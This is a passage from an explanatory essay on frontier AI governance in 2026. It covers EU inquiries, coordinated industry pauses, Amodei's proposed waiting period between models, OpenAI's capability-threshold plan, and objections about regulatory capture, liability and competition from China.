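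By mid-October, the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. It plans to open formal investigations as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on the 4th. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law has the same gap as the early frameworks, because its strongest controls begin only when a model reaches customers.

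New York cannot yet enforce its act. The strongest intervention of 2026, the American order that took Fable 5 offline for 19 days, used export controls rather than a frontier safety law. Enforcement has begun, but no completed case yet shows how the frontier laws will penalize a company that breaks its own framework.

### From separate holds to a shared pace

When all the leading developers hold back together, users have fewer alternatives and no participant loses its position to another. A joint hold therefore reduces D, and it increases R because it covers several companies' models. This is why companies that doubted the value of stopping alone spent much of 2026 asking for a way to slow down together.

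Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause on the condition that well-resourced leading developers in several countries stop on the same terms. A month later, employees of competing companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. The published list of signatories reached 1,386 names, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg.

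The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that competitive pressure stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. Asking only for the option makes the statement easier to sign and weaker as evidence of what the signatories would give up. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added that the effort would work only if it were international and that a bad version could make things worse.

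The companies' leaders went further on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Yet 佘 points out that the same companies kept releasing flagship models through September and October. They could reply that pacing doesn't mean stopping, but nobody has defined the pace, so almost any release schedule is compatible with it.

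On 30 November, Amodei tried to define it. He wants legislation built on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen report that he would also let the government block training or releases.

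The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next shared threshold, and the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. According to Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei worries more about how fast AI improves, while Altman and Brockman worry more about how much smarter than people it becomes.

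OpenAI's plan amounts to a frontier safety framework with the same thresholds for every company, which would address the unfairness of one stopping while another continues. Measurement problems would remain, and could be worse, because there is no agreed scale for how far a machine's intelligence exceeds a person's. Altman and Brockman also discuss sharing each model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Rivals could then use it to compare even unreleased models, though skill at predicting text is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

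Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could agree on common tests sooner than a legislature. But its members would have an incentive to choose standards they already meet, and it would have no power over an open-weight developer that didn't join.

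### What a waiting period would slow

The proposed wait is the most concrete of these ideas, and its effect depends on how quickly companies build models. The table assumes that work on the next model stops completely during the wait, but researchers could continue with older models, so the real slowdown would be smaller.

| Wait after each model | Models a year if each takes 180 days to build | Models a year if each takes 30 days |
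|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| 14 days | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| 60 days | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 90 days | 1.4 | 3.0 |

A fixed wait has little effect while development is slow, and slows it most when AI has made it fast. On these assumptions, a 90-day wait would allow no more than about four generations a year even if building a model took no time, while Anthropic's 14-day version would allow 26. Amodei says, correctly, that 14 days is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting to improve its successor, but that wait would barely restrain a company that built a new model every month.

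The Straits Times cites investor pressure as the reason for the gap between the 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. The displacement argument also explains the gap, since a company that waits alone loses ground each day, while a law would make its main rivals wait too. Legislators would need to define which models count, or a company could avoid the wait by describing each improvement as too small to trigger it.

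### The objections

**Regulatory capture.** David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan an attempt to write rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. Audits and risk assessments are largely fixed costs. A programme costing $6.5 million a year would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $65 billion in revenue, but 13% at a startup with $50 million. In October, Sacks also objected to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. He warned that its threshold of 10^25 computing operations would eventually cover much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

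He is right about the threshold, since a fixed amount of computing gets cheaper every year. California responded by adding a revenue test, which exempts small companies whatever they train. But that includes small companies with dangerous models, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and customise. A better rule would probably exempt small companies from most of the paperwork but still require every developer to test for the most dangerous capabilities before publishing a model's weights.

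In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily if they wanted to, and to stop seeking a waiver from competition law "so you can form a cartel". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies. From 9 December, the EU will apply strict liability to standalone software, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless.

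Liability would raise the share of the harm that a company expects to bear, and so make holds more likely. But a company can't pay more than it has. If a catastrophe costs $5 trillion and the company responsible is worth $1 trillion, at least four fifths of the loss falls on others. Amodei therefore wants regulation in addition to liability, and says that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. He also says that competition law makes some useful forms of coordination difficult without government support. Fear of a cartel is reasonable, because an agreement to release products more slowly could also keep prices high. A public law that made every company wait equally long would carry less of that risk than a private agreement.

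The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the proposal came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion. A company can call for everyone to pause without expecting to pause itself if it thinks others will refuse. Anthropic's later delay and its 14-day trial are better evidence of sincerity because they bind Anthropic while its rivals continue, though both are small compared with what it asks of the industry. Doubts about Amodei's motives don't show that the rules he proposes would fail.

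The best open-weight model, Kimi, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot and trails the leading American models by 93 days. If American companies slowed to half their usual speed and Moonshot kept its current pace, Kimi would catch up in 186 days. The Council on Foreign Relations says a slowdown across several countries would be an extremely complex form of arms control. It is harder for a government to tell what a data centre is training than to count missiles by satellite.

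Amodei replies that America can slow China in other ways, chiefly by restricting its access to advanced chips, and that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also wants talks with China about safety, and the two countries have begun to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz agrees about the chips and thinks there is room for precaution. The open-weight measurements support this last point only in part, because a three-month gap does not leave much room. The real gap is probably longer, since the leaders have unreleased models.

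How much the objection matters also depends on the type of danger. For misuse, a slowdown that excludes open-weight developers could lose most of its value within months. For accidents, American companies would still remove their own share of the risk even if China never joined, provided Chinese developers did not respond by taking more risks.

None of these proposals is law yet. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to have a better chance after Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress instead replaced state laws with weaker national ones, companies could lose the legal duty to follow their own frameworks, the main requirement California has made binding so far.
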